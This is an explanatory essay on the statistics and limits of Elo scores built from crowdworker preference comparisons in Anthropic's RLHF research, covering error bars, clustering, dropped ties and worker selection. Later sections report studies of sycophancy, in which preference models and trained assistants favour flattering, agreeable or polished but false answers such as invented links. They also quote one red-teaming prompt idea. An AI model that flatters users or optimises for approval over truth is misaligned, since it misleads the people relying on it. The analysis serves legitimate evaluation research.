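Suppose players A and B both start at 1400 with K = 32, play each other twice, and win one game each. If A wins first, A rises to 1416 and B falls to 1384. A's expected result in the second game is now 0.546, so A loses about 17.5 points by losing it. A finishes at 1398.5 and B at 1401.5. If B wins first instead, A finishes ahead. A maximum likelihood fit gives the players equal scores in either order, because equation B.1 contains only the number of wins.

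The two procedures are still closely related. Olesker-Taylor (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, notes that the chess update is a small gradient ascent step on the same likelihood, taken after each game with a fixed step size. Later games can therefore partly undo the effect of earlier ones, which only adds noise when the models don't change.

Boubdir and colleagues measured that noise by simulating 1,000 comparisons between two models and shuffling their order. The ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of the time. Near 50%, ratings from a single order could put the worse model ahead, so they recommended averaging over at least 100 shuffles. They list both Anthropic papers among the uses of Elo scores for language models, but this problem doesn't affect Anthropic's scores because Anthropic's researchers fitted all the wins together.

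Chatbot Arena, the public voting site, began with chess-style updates and switched to a maximum likelihood fit in December 2023. The operators switched because they had the full history of votes and most of the models didn't change, according to LMSYS's announcement, *Chatbot Arena* (2023). Before the switch, they averaged ratings over 1,000 shuffles of the votes, and the new method produced almost the same ranking.

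### What the fit assumes

The fit gives each model a single score, regardless of the topic or the worker. Suppose workers prefer model A 90% of the time on coding requests and 50% of the time on everything else. If half the requests are about code, A's overall win rate is 70% and its lead is 147 Elo points. If only a quarter are about code, the same two models produce a win rate of 60% and a lead of 70 points.

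Elo scores hide disagreement between workers in the same way. If half of them choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose B 80% of the time, the models get equal scores, as they would if nobody could tell them apart. Lambert makes a similar objection to preference models in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, saying that they compress helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length into one number, along with the psychology of the people choosing. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes versions of the model that allow for some of this, including some with separate strengths for hidden groups and others that adjust for circumstances, such as playing at home in sport. Anthropic's equation has no such terms.

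The strengths also have to stay constant while the comparisons are being collected. Anthropic's model snapshots didn't change, but a model's measured strength also depends on the workers' standards, which could change. LMSYS had this problem when it separated two versions of GPT-4 that it had previously counted as one model. The older version scored 1201 and the newer one 1152, and LMSYS couldn't tell at first whether users preferred the older version or the users had changed.

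Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if the choices are independent. Four choices from one conversation share a worker, a topic and most of their dialogue history, so they usually carry less information than four choices from separate conversations, and this mainly affects the error bars.

The model also requires a strict form of transitivity, in which the odds of A beating C equal the odds of A beating B multiplied by the odds of B beating C. With twelve language models, the fit has to reproduce the win rates of 66 pairs using only 11 independent score differences. Bai and colleagues doubted that large leads add up exactly, and *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) cites earlier criticism that the Bradley-Terry model describes human preferences inaccurately.

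Every choice that enters the fit counts as one full win. Workers could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but a slight preference and an overwhelming one had the same effect on the score. Anthropic also left out the choices about which workers were unsure. This can widen the gap between models, because it discards evidence that workers often couldn't tell which was better. For example, suppose workers are unsure in 200 of 1,000 comparisons and choose model A in 512 of the other 800. Without the unsure choices, A wins 64% and leads by 100 points. LMSYS counts a tie as half a win for each side, which would give A 61.2% and a lead of 79 points.

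### An arbitrary zero and unequal steps

Equation B.1 uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change the fit. In the three-model example, scores of 186, 93 and 0 for A, B and C fit exactly as well as 0, −93 and −186. Researchers need an extra rule to get a single set of scores. Fang and colleagues give two common ones, fixing one model's score or making all the scores add up to zero.

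An Elo score by itself doesn't show how good a model is. Chatbot Arena listed GPT-4 Turbo at 1217 in December 2023, and *PsychePass* (2026), a tournament that rates language models as therapists, sets its baseline at 100. Comparing either number with an Anthropic score would be meaningless. The same is true of comparing a model's helpfulness score with its harmlessness score. The two come from different comparisons, so 150 points on both doesn't mean the model is equally good at both.

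Differences between scores do have a meaning, but equal differences don't correspond to equal changes in win rate.

| Lead over the reference model | Win rate against it | Gain from the last 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | |
| 100 | 64.0% | 14.0 percentage points |
| 200 | 76.0% | 12.0 |
| 300 | 84.9% | 8.9 |
| 400 | 90.9% | 6.0 |
| 500 | 94.7% | 3.8 |

Each additional 100 Elo points multiplies a model's odds of winning by about 1.78. This raises a 50% win rate to 64%, but it adds less than four percentage points to a 91% win rate because there are few losses left to turn into wins. If a new snapshot is 400 points above the reference and the previous one was 300 above, the win rate against the reference rises only from about 85% to 91%, but workers comparing the two snapshots directly should still prefer the new one 64% of the time.

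Large Elo leads are sensitive to small changes in the data. Raising a win rate from 50% to 51% adds 7 Elo points, while raising it from 95% to 96% adds about 41. A few crowdworkers' choices can therefore change a very high score as much as a real improvement would change a score near the middle of the scale.

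## Estimating noise and error bars

An Elo score can be inaccurate because of sampling error, random mistakes by workers, or systematic bias. Sampling error arises because researchers collect a limited number of choices, so another week of conversations would have given a slightly different win rate. Random mistakes happen when a worker misreads a response or clicks the wrong button. Systematic bias is a leaning many workers share, such as a preference for long responses. More comparisons reduce sampling error but don't correct for mistakes or bias, and error bars usually cover only sampling error.

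### From a win rate to a standard error

Suppose again that workers chose model A in 640 of 1,000 comparisons, a lead of about 100 Elo points. The standard error is how much a result would typically vary if the researchers repeated the test. For a win rate *p* from *n* independent comparisons, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is √(0.64 × 0.36/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points.

The lead in Elo points is 173.7 × log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and its slope with respect to *p* is 173.7/(*p*(1 − *p*)). At a win rate of 64%, each extra percentage point therefore adds about 7.5 Elo points. Multiplying the slope by the standard error of the win rate gives

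standard error in Elo points = 173.7/√(*n* × *p*(1 − *p*))

which is about 11 points in this example. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 78 to 122 points.

| Comparisons | Standard error at a 50% win rate | At 64% | At 91% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 36 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 11 | 19 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 6.0 |

Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Large leads also have larger errors than small ones. The top row is only a rough guide, because *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against this kind of interval with fewer than a few hundred data points.

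*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026), a study of votes on Chatbot Arena, estimates that about 260 direct votes give a pair's win rate to within 3 percentage points, or about 21 Elo points when the win rate is near 50%. This is precise enough to show that an RLHF model beats a context-distilled one by 200 points, but not to separate two snapshots 20 points apart. Researchers would need about 1,200 direct comparisons for a 20-point lead to be twice its standard error.

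### Choices that share a worker or a conversation

The formula assumes independent choices, but choices from the same conversation or the same worker tend to be alike. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. They measure how similar the choices within it are with a correlation, which is 0 for independent choices and 1 for choices that always match. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, called the design effect, for clusters of *m* choices with correlation *ρ*:

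design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Dividing the number of choices by the design effect gives the number of independent choices that would be equally informative. The standard error grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect. The correlations in the next table are illustrative values, not estimates from Anthropic's data.

| Assumption about the 1,000 choices | Design effect | Equivalent independent choices | Standard error in Elo points |
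|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 | 1,000 | 11 |
| 4 per conversation, correlation 0.2 | 1.6 | 625 | 14 |
| 20 workers with 50 each, correlation 0.05 | 3.45 | 290 | 21 |
| Both kinds of correlation | 3.9 | 256 | 23 |

Even a correlation of 0.05 means that workers differ noticeably in how much they like model A. If model A's average win rate is 64%, its win rate would be between 53% and 75% for about two-thirds of the workers. With only 20 workers, the result depends partly on which 20 people took part.

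Collecting more choices from the same people reduces the standard error only slightly. If those 20 workers made 10,000 choices instead of 1,000, it would fall from 21 points to 18, whereas 10,000 choices from 200 workers would bring it down to about 7. This matters for Anthropic's scores because the company gave its high-priority tasks to only around 30 select workers.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* also reports measured correlations, though from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, rather than from conversations. The exam has 14 subjects with an average of about 859 questions each. Across nine pairs of models with neighbouring ranks, the median correlation within a subject was 0.001, but each subject had so many questions that the median design effect was 1.88. For one pair, the design effect was 31.5 because most of the gap between the two models came from a few subjects.

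Researchers who have the individual choices can calculate the correction from the data instead of assuming a correlation. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives a formula by Miller for doing this. For every pair of results in the same cluster, the formula multiplies their deviations from the average and adds the products to the variance. If results in a cluster tend to fall on the same side of the average, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

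The right way to cluster votes depends on how researchers ran the test. *CoArena* (2026), a platform for comparing AI agents that operate computers, groups votes by judge because each judge casts many votes with the same leanings. *RankJudge* (2026), in which several language models judge the same pair of conversations, groups votes by pair because an ambiguous pair can mislead many judges. Each of Anthropic's conversations had a single worker, so grouping by worker would also account for similarity among votes from the same conversation. With so few workers, however, the correction would be uncertain.

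### The errors and counts that Anthropic published

Bai and colleagues estimated both their Elo scores and the errors on them by maximum likelihood. A sharply peaked likelihood means a small error. They describe no adjustment for choices that share a worker or conversation, so they probably treated all choices as independent, and the errors are probably too small. Readers can convert a published score into a win rate, but the explanation of the Elo tests doesn't state how many comparisons each score is based on.

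Anthropic published some comparison counts in a later paper, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022). The researchers trained assistants to be harmless using feedback from a language model instead of human harmlessness labels, and tested them with the same Elo procedure. They collected 10,274 helpfulness comparisons and 8,135 others, presumably for harmlessness, to test 24 snapshots. Their chart of scores by model size has error bars, but they left them out of a chart of the training runs to keep it readable.

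These totals allow a rough estimate of the sampling error. Twenty-four snapshots form 276 pairs, so if the researchers had spread the helpfulness comparisons evenly, each pair would have had about 37. A direct win rate from 37 comparisons has a standard error of about 57 Elo points. The joint fit is much more precise because it also uses each snapshot's results against the other 22. If all the win rates were near 50%, the standard error of the difference between any two snapshots would be about 16 points for helpfulness and 18 for harmlessness. Clustering, an uneven spread of comparisons, or win rates far from 50% would increase both figures.

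If the April tests were of similar size, sampling error couldn't explain a lead of several hundred points over the context-distilled model, but a difference of 20 or 30 points between two RLHF snapshots could easily be due to chance.

### Mistakes shrink a lead, but bias can create one

Suppose workers should prefer model A 80% of the time, but they flip 20% of their choices at random. Model A then wins 80% of the comparisons it should win and 20% of those it should lose, so its observed win rate is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. Its Elo lead shrinks from 241 points to 131.

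| True lead in Elo points | Lead after flipping 20% of choices |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 59 |
| 241 | 131 |
| 400 | 187 |

If 20% of choices are flipped, the largest leads shrink most. Even a model that deserved to win every comparison would have an observed win rate of 80%, so no lead could appear larger than 241 points. More comparisons would only measure the reduced lead more precisely. Small leads also become harder to detect, and researchers need about 2.8 times as many comparisons to find one with the same confidence.

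Workers' random mistakes pull every win rate towards 50%, which makes the better model's lead look smaller. As long as workers are right more often than wrong, these mistakes don't reverse the lead on average. If Anthropic's workers made many such mistakes, the RLHF models' true lead over the context-distilled models was larger than the published one.

A bias shared by workers can make one of two equally good models appear better. Suppose models A and B are equally good, but A always writes the longer response. If workers judge on merit 80% of the time and otherwise pick the longer response, A wins 0.8 × 50% + 20%, or 60%, of comparisons and appears to lead by 70 Elo points. With 10,000 independent comparisons, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 63 to 77 points, excluding the true difference of zero. RLHF increases this risk because it trains a model towards what workers choose,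 including any features they favour for poor reasons.

Some researchers estimate the quality of the workers as well as the models. *am-ELO* (2025) describes a maximum likelihood fit that estimates each worker's ability and weights their votes accordingly. This can reduce the effect of careless workers, but a fit based only on votes can't reveal a bias that all the workers share, because they agree with one another and so look competent.

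The Elo fit can also introduce bias. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* found that Chatbot Arena scores understate the log-odds between closely related models, such as two versions of one model, by about 9%, so a true lead of 100 Elo points would appear as about 91. In simulations, estimating a pair's win rate from votes against other opponents gave an error of about 2.5 percentage points, no matter how many votes there were, while direct votes between the two models avoided the bias. Anthropic's snapshots from one training run are also closely related, so if the same pattern holds for them, a joint fit may slightly understate the progress from one snapshot to the next.

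### Throwing out the unsure choices

The longer instructions told workers to pick a button near the middle of the preference scale when two responses were equally helpful or unhelpful, especially if both had serious problems. The more of these unsure choices the researchers left out of the Elo fit, the more one model's lead over another could widen.

Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons workers choose model A 390 times, choose model B 210 times, and are unsure 400 times. If the researchers discard the unsure choices, A has a win rate of 65% and a lead of about 108 Elo points. If they give each model half of the unsure choices, A has a win rate of 59% and a lead of about 63 points. The choice of rule therefore changes the lead by about 45 points, which is more than the standard errors of about 15 and 9 points.

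Both figures are correct. The 108-point lead predicts which response workers will choose when they have a clear preference, while the 63-point lead also counts cases where they can't tell the responses apart as evidence that the models are similar. The 63-point lead is probably more informative for someone deciding whether to switch assistants, because the switch would make no clear difference 40% of the time.

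Other rankings, such as Chatbot Arena's, keep the ties. *SciArena* (2025), where people compare answers to questions about scientific literature, also splits ties evenly between the two models.

Bai and colleagues don't report how many choices they discarded. The share was probably higher when they compared neighbouring snapshots than when they compared an RLHF model with a context-distilled one, because similar responses are harder to tell apart. If so, discarding choices widened small Elo gaps by a larger factor than big ones. Discarding choices also removed steps at which both models had failed badly, so those failures didn't affect the scores.

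### How often researchers and workers agreed

To estimate how reliable the workers' choices were, Anthropic researchers labelled about 320 comparisons from the static test set, which they had kept out of training. The researchers agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor compared with similar projects. The standard error of this figure is about 2.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 58% to 68%, clearly above the 50% expected from coin flips.

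The researchers also suspected they had drawn a poor sample. The preference model (PM) predicted the workers' choices several percentage points less accurately on these comparisons than on the full test set, so the comparisons may have been unusually hard to judge.

We can estimate how often choices were flipped from the agreement rate if we assume that every comparison has one better response, and that the researcher and the worker each miss it independently at the same rate *f*. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − *f*)² + *f*². At 63% agreement, each is wrong just under 25% of the time, with a range of about 20% to 30% over the confidence interval. If the researchers had always been right, the workers would have been wrong 37% of the time.

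These rates make the example of 20% flipped choices look realistic, but they don't apply directly to the Elo tests. In most of the static data, workers compared two responses from the same kind of model, which are probably harder to rank than a response from an RLHF model and one from a context-distilled model. Some disagreements must also have been differences of taste rather than mistakes.

The largest PM agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did. It was trained on tens of thousands of choices by many workers, so individual errors would have partly cancelled out. This suggests that some of the workers' disagreement with the researchers was random, although a slight difference on 320 comparisons is weak evidence.

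### Why agreement checks didn't work for open conversations

Companies that hire people to label data often check their work against "golden" labels. Researchers review a few examples carefully, mix them into everyone's work, and see who matches the expected answers. They also give some examples to several people and measure how often those people agree.

In an appendix, Bai and colleagues explain why they couldn't easily use these methods. Workers held their own conversations, so they weren't all judging the same material. The researchers tried having workers review one another's conversations by rating the response comparisons and the overall quality, but agreement between the original worker and the reviewer was a poor guide to a conversation's quality. More sophisticated conversations led to harder choices, so workers who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement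 scores. Rewarding high agreement would have encouraged easy topics. Anthropic also updated its models frequently, so the difficulty of the choices kept changing.

The researchers then considered judging workers by how well they reviewed other people's conversations. But their own spot-checks showed that workers who reviewed well didn't necessarily write good conversations themselves. Bai and colleagues expected to find better methods later, and noted that they had achieved their results without sophisticated quality controls.

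That is a reasonable defence of the training data, because a PM can learn from noisy choices if it has enough of them. It is less reassuring for the Elo scores, because correcting a lead for random mistakes requires knowing how common they were. One remedy would be to have several other workers choose between the same two responses in a random sample of test steps. Their agreement would give an error rate for the test itself, although people who read a conversation afterwards may judge it differently from the person who took part.

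### How much a ranking depends on a few votes

Fitting all the votes together avoids the order effects that Boubdir and colleagues found with simulated votes in 2023, but it does not remove sampling error. If each crowdworker has a 51% chance of choosing model A over model B, A will still win fewer than half of 1,000 comparisons about a quarter of the time.

Later studies used real votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking (*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, 2025). They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, dropped the most influential ones, and refitted the scores to confirm the change. On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes put a different model first. The new leader, a version of GPT-4, had lost those two comparisons to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

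Such surprising losses have a large influence because each vote changes the scores in proportion to the difference between the result and the prediction. When a model with a predicted win rate of 95% loses, its score falls 19 times as much as it would have risen with a win. A careless click therefore distorts the scores more in a test between a strong RLHF model and a weak baseline than in a test between two similar snapshots.

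Confidence intervals don't fully solve the problem. Chatbot Arena's operators also rank models by bootstrap intervals, which they compute by repeatedly resampling the votes and refitting the scores. Huang and colleagues found that these rankings could also change when they dropped a small fraction of the votes. A bootstrap that draws individual votes also ignores clustering. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French arena Compar:IA, includes a check that resamples whole weeks of votes, but cautions that this doesn't replace grouping votes by user. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) extends the work on dropped votes to other small changes in the data. Across seven datasets, changing fewer than 1% of the comparisons substantially affected which models ranked near the top.

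These are worst cases, in which researchers search for the most damaging votes, and they mainly affect models with close scores. On MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions with expert judges, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes to change the leader. They attribute this robustness to the judges and the questions, but MT-bench also compares only six models, which may leave wider gaps between their scores.

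Larger leads are also harder to reverse in Anthropic's scores. In 1,000 direct comparisons between two models, someone would have to remove 281 of the leader's wins to reverse a 100-point lead, but only 29 to reverse a 10-point lead.

Huang and colleagues recommend asking voters how confident they are, so that a hesitant choice can count for less than a firm one. Anthropic already collected confidence ratings in 2022 but didn't use them to weight the choices.

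## Judging what the workers could judge

Collecting more votes reduces the effect of careless ones, but it can't correct a mistake that all the workers make. The meaning of Anthropic's Elo scores therefore depends on who the workers were and what they could notice.

### Who made the choices

Bai and colleagues started with Mechanical Turk workers who lived in the United States and held the platform's "Masters" qualification, a mark of a good work record. They also tried the general and international workforce, whose data looked considerably worse in spot-checks, but they did not study the difference systematically.

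Roughly 20 workers produced about 80% of the data, and the researchers evaluated only those 20. They read the workers' conversations for sophistication and variety, then made a list of select workers to keep for the rest of the project. They also banned a few people whose data was very poor and hired others through Upwork after a similarly light check.

The select group had around 30 people, about half from each platform. The Mechanical Turk half took on more tasks and worked faster, usually supplying 80–85% of the group's weekly comparisons, so about 15 people made most of the group's choices. A second group of Mechanical Turk workers mainly did red-teaming, and worked less regularly. If Anthropic divided the Elo tests in the same way, the helpfulness and harmlessness scores came from partly different people.

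The researchers picked the select workers for their writing. They conjectured that people who wrote well and drew the AI into interesting discussions would also tend to be better judges of its responses. They could easily assess writing by reading a few conversations, but they had no correct answers against which to check the workers' choices between responses. They also hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as worthwhile as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

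Bai and colleagues never tested the conjecture directly, and their later checks give it little support. The workers agreed with Anthropic researchers only about 63% of the time, and the best reviewers of other people's conversations weren't reliably the best writers. Both measures were noisy, so they are only weak evidence against it. A direct test would have every worker judge the same few hundred pairs of responses, each pair with a factual error planted in one response, and compare the good writers' results with everyone else's.

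### The workers changed during the project

The workforce changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues thought its quality probably improved. Selection alone would tend to improve it, and the workers also received guidance. The researchers talked to the select group every day on Slack, where they discussed difficult cases. Partway through, they sent suggestions for more advanced conversations, such as asking the model to summarise an article in exactly two bullet points, answer questions about a long document, or admit that it was an AI. For red-teaming, they suggested thanking the model for advice on robbing a bank that it had supposedly given the day before, and asking for more.

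Within a single test, worker quality gives neither model an advantage, because the same people judge both. Comparisons between early and late tests are less reliable. Suppose careful judges would prefer model A to model B 80% of the time. If workers flip 25% of their choices by mistake, A wins 65% and leads by 108 Elo points. If a more careful group flips only 15%, A wins 71% and leads by 156 points, which is 48 more even though neither model has changed.

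The change in workers also complicates the evidence for online training. Anthropic collected the online data last, when the workforce was probably at its best. Models trained on that data may have improved because workers saw better responses, which is the researchers' explanation, or because workers chose more carefully. The researchers ran a controlled experiment with equal amounts of data and identical training settings, but the late data still came from the later workforce. They could have separated the two explanations by asking one group of workers to rejudge a sample of pairs from every round.

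### Falsehoods that workers rewarded

Anthropic told the workers that "lying isn't helpful". On a separate page linked from the task, the researchers warned that the model often made up facts, statistics and websites, and asked workers to check specific claims. They used the example of someone who wants to introduce a new dog to a cat. The bad answers included a link to an invented website, a made-up statistic about 70% of pet owners, and a story about the assistant's son, who was supposedly an animal expert.

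Workers still often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work. Bai and colleagues hadn't expected much fact-checking, but they noted that a dead link is probably one of the simplest lies to expose. They don't explain why workers missed these links. Possible reasons are that a link makes a response look well researched, that a worker on a fixed fee per task loses money by checking, and that some workers may never have opened the longer instructions. A response with a plausible but invented link could therefore beat one stating that the model couldn't search the internet.

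Other errors take more than a click to find. When Anthropic compared its models with professional writers, one prompt asked for the origin of the word "gaol". The writer called it a variant of "jail", traced it to Medieval Latin "gabiola" and Old French "gayole", and noted that experts disagree about the origin. The RLHF model gave different source words, "gaolium" and "gaolie", and added that people still occasionally use "gaol" for low-security prisons. Bai and colleagues wrote that the model made some subtle mistakes that most readers would struggle to detect without reference material.

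They concluded that once errors become subtle enough, human feedback no longer penalises them properly. RLHF then doesn't train a model to prefer a true answer to a false one that sounds equally good. Elo scores have the same limit, because a worker who can't tell a right etymology from a wrong one has to choose on some other basis, such as style. If a later model made half as many of these errors, its score might be the same.

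The preference model (PM) trained on the workers' choices had a related weakness. Bai and colleagues tested it on pairs in which researchers had already decided which response was better, and it picked that response 86% of the time. In three pairs it was confidently wrong, each time scoring a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the PM scored a detailed explanation with the wrong number of electors far above an apology and a suggestion to try Google. Anthropic researchers had written the misleading explanation, so it probably differed from the model-written responses in the training data. That difference may explain the error at least as well as the workers' habits do.

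The workers' choices carried some information about truth. RLHF raised the large models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the gain grew with model size. Bai and colleagues presumed that the instruction to reward honesty contributed. Workers may have recognised popular myths more easily than an unfamiliar word history or an invented address.

### Crowdworkers and experts

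Studies of other labelling tasks give some idea of how much a judge's skill matters. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), German speakers from Prolific, another online labour market, labelled TikTok material for hate speech. An expert then labelled 120 of the same items without seeing the workers' answers. The expert agreed with the workers' majority label on 88.3% of the items, and on 96.3% of those where the workers were unanimous.

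The expert agreed less with individual workers than with the majority. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The expert scored 0.73 with the majority and averaged 0.65 with individual workers. The workers averaged 0.47 with one another.

In Anthropic's Elo tests, a single worker made each choice. If workers flip 25% of their choices independently, the majority of three workers would flip about 16%. In the example above, that would raise model A's lead from 108 points to about 152, close to the more careful group's 156. But a majority vote would not correct the error if all three workers trusted a plausible but false link.

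*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared crowdworkers and language models with other human coders on text-labelling tasks. The crowdworkers consistently agreed with those coders less often than the language models did. They also disagreed more among themselves on ambiguous texts. The chance that two of their labels differed was 10 percentage points higher when the other coders had disagreed about a text than when they had been unanimous.

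Judging tone requires skill too. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), experts and crowdworkers rated how much empathy a response conveyed. In some of the conversations the researchers chose as examples, one crowdworker rated a response as dismissive and another rated it as validating, but the experts never disagreed this way. The researchers suggested that the crowdworkers had missed nuances or paid too little attention to context.

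These results apply only partly to Anthropic's workers, who had a lot of practice and judged conversations they had started themselves. A person who asked for a short email knows better than any expert whether the draft suits the purpose. But an expert can better judge the answer to a factual question, because people usually ask about things they don't already know.

### The same people trained and tested the models

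The workers who judged the finished models came from the same pool as those who supplied the training data, so RLHF had trained the assistants to please much the same people who later scored them. Bai and colleagues also added the workers' choices from those tests to the training data.

Workers' choices between two snapshots can influence the next preference model. Suppose several prolific workers like responses that open with a compliment. If they choose those responses one week, the next preference model scores compliments higher, and the next assistant offers more of them. The same workers then prefer the new assistant, and its Elo score rises even if its advice is no better. About 15 people supplied most of the select group's choices, so even a taste that few others share could have this effect.

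The researchers tested their preference models on comparisons set aside before training, but that doesn't rule out a model fitting the taste of the workers it was trained on. A random split would leave the same prolific workers on both sides. Using one group of workers for training and another for the Elo tests would reveal more. If a new model won 70% of comparisons with the first group and 60% with the second, its lead would be 147 and 70 Elo points respectively. Provided both groups asked for similar things and chose equally carefully, the 77-point difference would come from the model's fit to the first group's taste.

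### What the released choices reward

Anthropic published its helpfulness comparisons, so later researchers could check the data for such tastes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for signs that workers rewarded sycophancy, which means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as by endorsing a mistaken belief. They had GPT-4 describe how the responses in 15,000 pairs differed on 23 features, including truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a statistical model to predict the workers' choices from these descriptions.

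The predictions of workers' choices were right for 71.3% of the held-out pairs, about as often as those of Anthropic's 52B preference model. With other features equal, workers were more likely to choose a response that matched the user's beliefs. This feature was consistently among the most predictive, though not always the top one. Workers were also more likely to choose a truthful response.

No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A model that gained 6 points in every comparison would win 56% of them instead of 50%, a lead of about 42 Elo points. An advantage of that size could explain a gap between neighbouring snapshots but not a lead of several hundred points. Several small advantages could add up, though.

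Agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model grade 18,060 cases from Anthropic's data on how far each response endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved endorsement. On a separate sample, the model matched the majority of human labellers on 275 of 299 items.

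Workers preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of cases and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a margin of 10.6 percentage points. In the other 39.6%, the two responses were equally agreeable. The margin varies with the kind of claim.

| User's claim | Margin in favour of the more agreeable response |
|---|---|
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | 15.1 points |
| Contested, on a moral or personal matter | 14.7 |
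| Valid, factual | 14.5 |
| Contested, factual | 9.8 |
| Invalid, on a moral or personal matter | 3.4 |

The workers rewarded agreement most when it was usually appropriate or at least defensible, and only slightly when the user was wrong on a moral or personal matter. This weakens the idea that they simply liked flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues caution that a model trained on such data could still learn to associate agreement with reward whether or not the user is right.

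Sharma and colleagues also tested what happens when the false answer is well written. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one of them and asks for a comment. For each, crowdworkers chose between a response that explained the mistake and a sycophantic response, which the researchers selected from 4,096 attempts for its high preference model score. Five workers judged each pair without internet access, and none of them was the user with the false belief. They tended to prefer the truthful response, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise.

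The preference model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained partly on the released helpfulness data, showed a similar pattern. On the hardest misconceptions, it preferred the sycophantic response 45% of the time. A truthful response could also lose because it explained too little. When the truthful response corrected the misconception without explaining why it was wrong, the preference model preferred the sycophantic one for 95% of all the misconceptions.

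The effect on trained assistants was mixed. Sharma and colleagues found that some kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's RLHF training, but some was already present at the start. When they used the same preference model to choose the best of several responses, two of the three kinds they measured decreased.

### Length and style

Workers could also have rewarded responses for being long or well presented. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), the chosen responses were only 2.87 words longer than the rejected ones on average. Bai and colleagues also capped most responses during RLHF training at 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which limited how much the models could raise their scores by writing longer responses.

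The French study *What Wins a Vote?* has more detailed figures, from 137,293 votes on the public arena Compar:IA. The researchers estimated how each of several features of a response related to winning, adjusting for the others and for which model wrote the response. The table shows the effect of a typical difference (one standard deviation) between two responses.

| Feature | Change in the odds of winning | Equivalent Elo lead |
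|---|---|---|
| More varied vocabulary | +16.8% | 27 points |
| More bold text | +11.0% | 18 |
| Greater length | +8.3% | 14 |

Bold text was associated with a 15.8% increase in the odds after a single message, but only 3.1% after several. Anthropic's workers made most of their choices in the middle of a conversation, so formatting may have influenced them less than it influences arena voters. But the French users chose whether to continue, and those who did may differ from the rest in other ways.

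A preference for style isn't necessarily a bias, because a clear layout or a fuller answer can be more useful. When the French researchers adjusted their ranking for all these features, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places. The adjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.64 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many independent tests of ability, compared with 0.72 for the unadjusted ranking. Correcting Anthropic's scores for length or style could likewise remove real differences in quality along with any bias.

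### Does pleasing users count as helping them?

An assistant exists to serve people, so pleasing representative users is arguably part of being helpful. On this view, the overlap between trainers and judges does little harm, because learning what ordinary people like makes a model more helpful, and a higher Elo score correctly reflects that improvement.

This defence requires the workers to resemble the users. Bai and colleagues likewise say their forecasts of what people will prefer hold only if the crowdworkers represent those people well. About 30 workers, many chosen for their writing, are a narrow sample of any public. The researchers thought most of them probably had little expertise in programming, for example, so a programmer couldn't rely on the scores to show how well a model helps with code. Paid work may also change how people choose. Lambert lists as open questions whether labels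 made at work transfer to end users and whether labellers follow their instructions or their own values.

Real users aren't necessarily stricter judges. Bhattacharjee and colleagues applied the same grading to votes from Chatbot Arena's visitors and to Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by people in five countries. The overall margin in favour of agreement was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a little below the figure for Anthropic's workers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment. When the user was wrong on a moral or personal matter, the margin was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 for Anthropic's workers and −2.3 in Community Alignment. This somewhat supports the defence, because Anthropic's workers don't look unusually easy to flatter. But "representative users" want different things in different settings, so a score can't measure a single public taste.

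A larger and more representative group might also overlook the same errors. *compar:IA* (2026), the French arena's own paper, acknowledges that some voters may not read both responses carefully and may go by length, tone or formatting. It regards many such tendencies as part of how people judge rather than as labelling errors. Replacing people with a language model doesn't solve the problem either. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), language models acting as judges favoured sycophantic responses about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for humans.

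The defence works best for qualities that users can judge as they read, such as tone, clarity and whether a draft email suits its purpose. If workers like a friendlier assistant, it is better in at least that respect. The defence fails for the dead link and the false etymology, since a person who likes such an answer at first would probably change their mind on learning the truth. Anthropic recorded each choice before the worker had used the answer for anything. Asking the same workers again, after they had followed the link or looked up the word, would show how many wins depended on errors they hadn't noticed.

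## Checking Elo scores against preference-model scores

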